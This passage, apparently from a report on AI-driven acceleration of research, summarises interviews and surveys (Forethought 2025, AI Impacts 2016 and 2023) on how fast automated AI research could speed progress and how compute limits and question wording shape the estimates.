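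Forethought's interviews with researchers from leading AI companies, also from 2025, come closest to isolating software. The interviewers asked five people to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, with no matching increase in compute. All five expected compute to be a significant constraint, but their estimates of the resulting pace of progress ranged from 2 to 20 times the recent pace. In the production function with equal weights, 900 times the labour gives a twofold speed-up if ρ is −1 and a 20-fold one if ρ is slightly above −0.1. The five therefore disagreed greatly about how soon chips would limit a software loop, and they are far too few to represent the field.

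The largest surveys are older and asked about technology in general. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It asked some of them to judge the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Just over half of them gave the argument about an even chance or better of being broadly correct. The group had put the same argument to a smaller sample in 2016, and 12% called it quite likely, 17% called it likely and 21% gave it about an even chance.

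The answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. The 2016 survey also asked how likely technological progress was to speed up dramatically, for instance tenfold, within two years of machines outperforming people at every task, and the median answer was only 20%. Neither question mentioned chips, so a respondent who expected an explosion could have been thinking of better software, robot-built factories or both. In both surveys, most of the people contacted did not reply, and those with strong views about the future of AI may have been more willing to answer.
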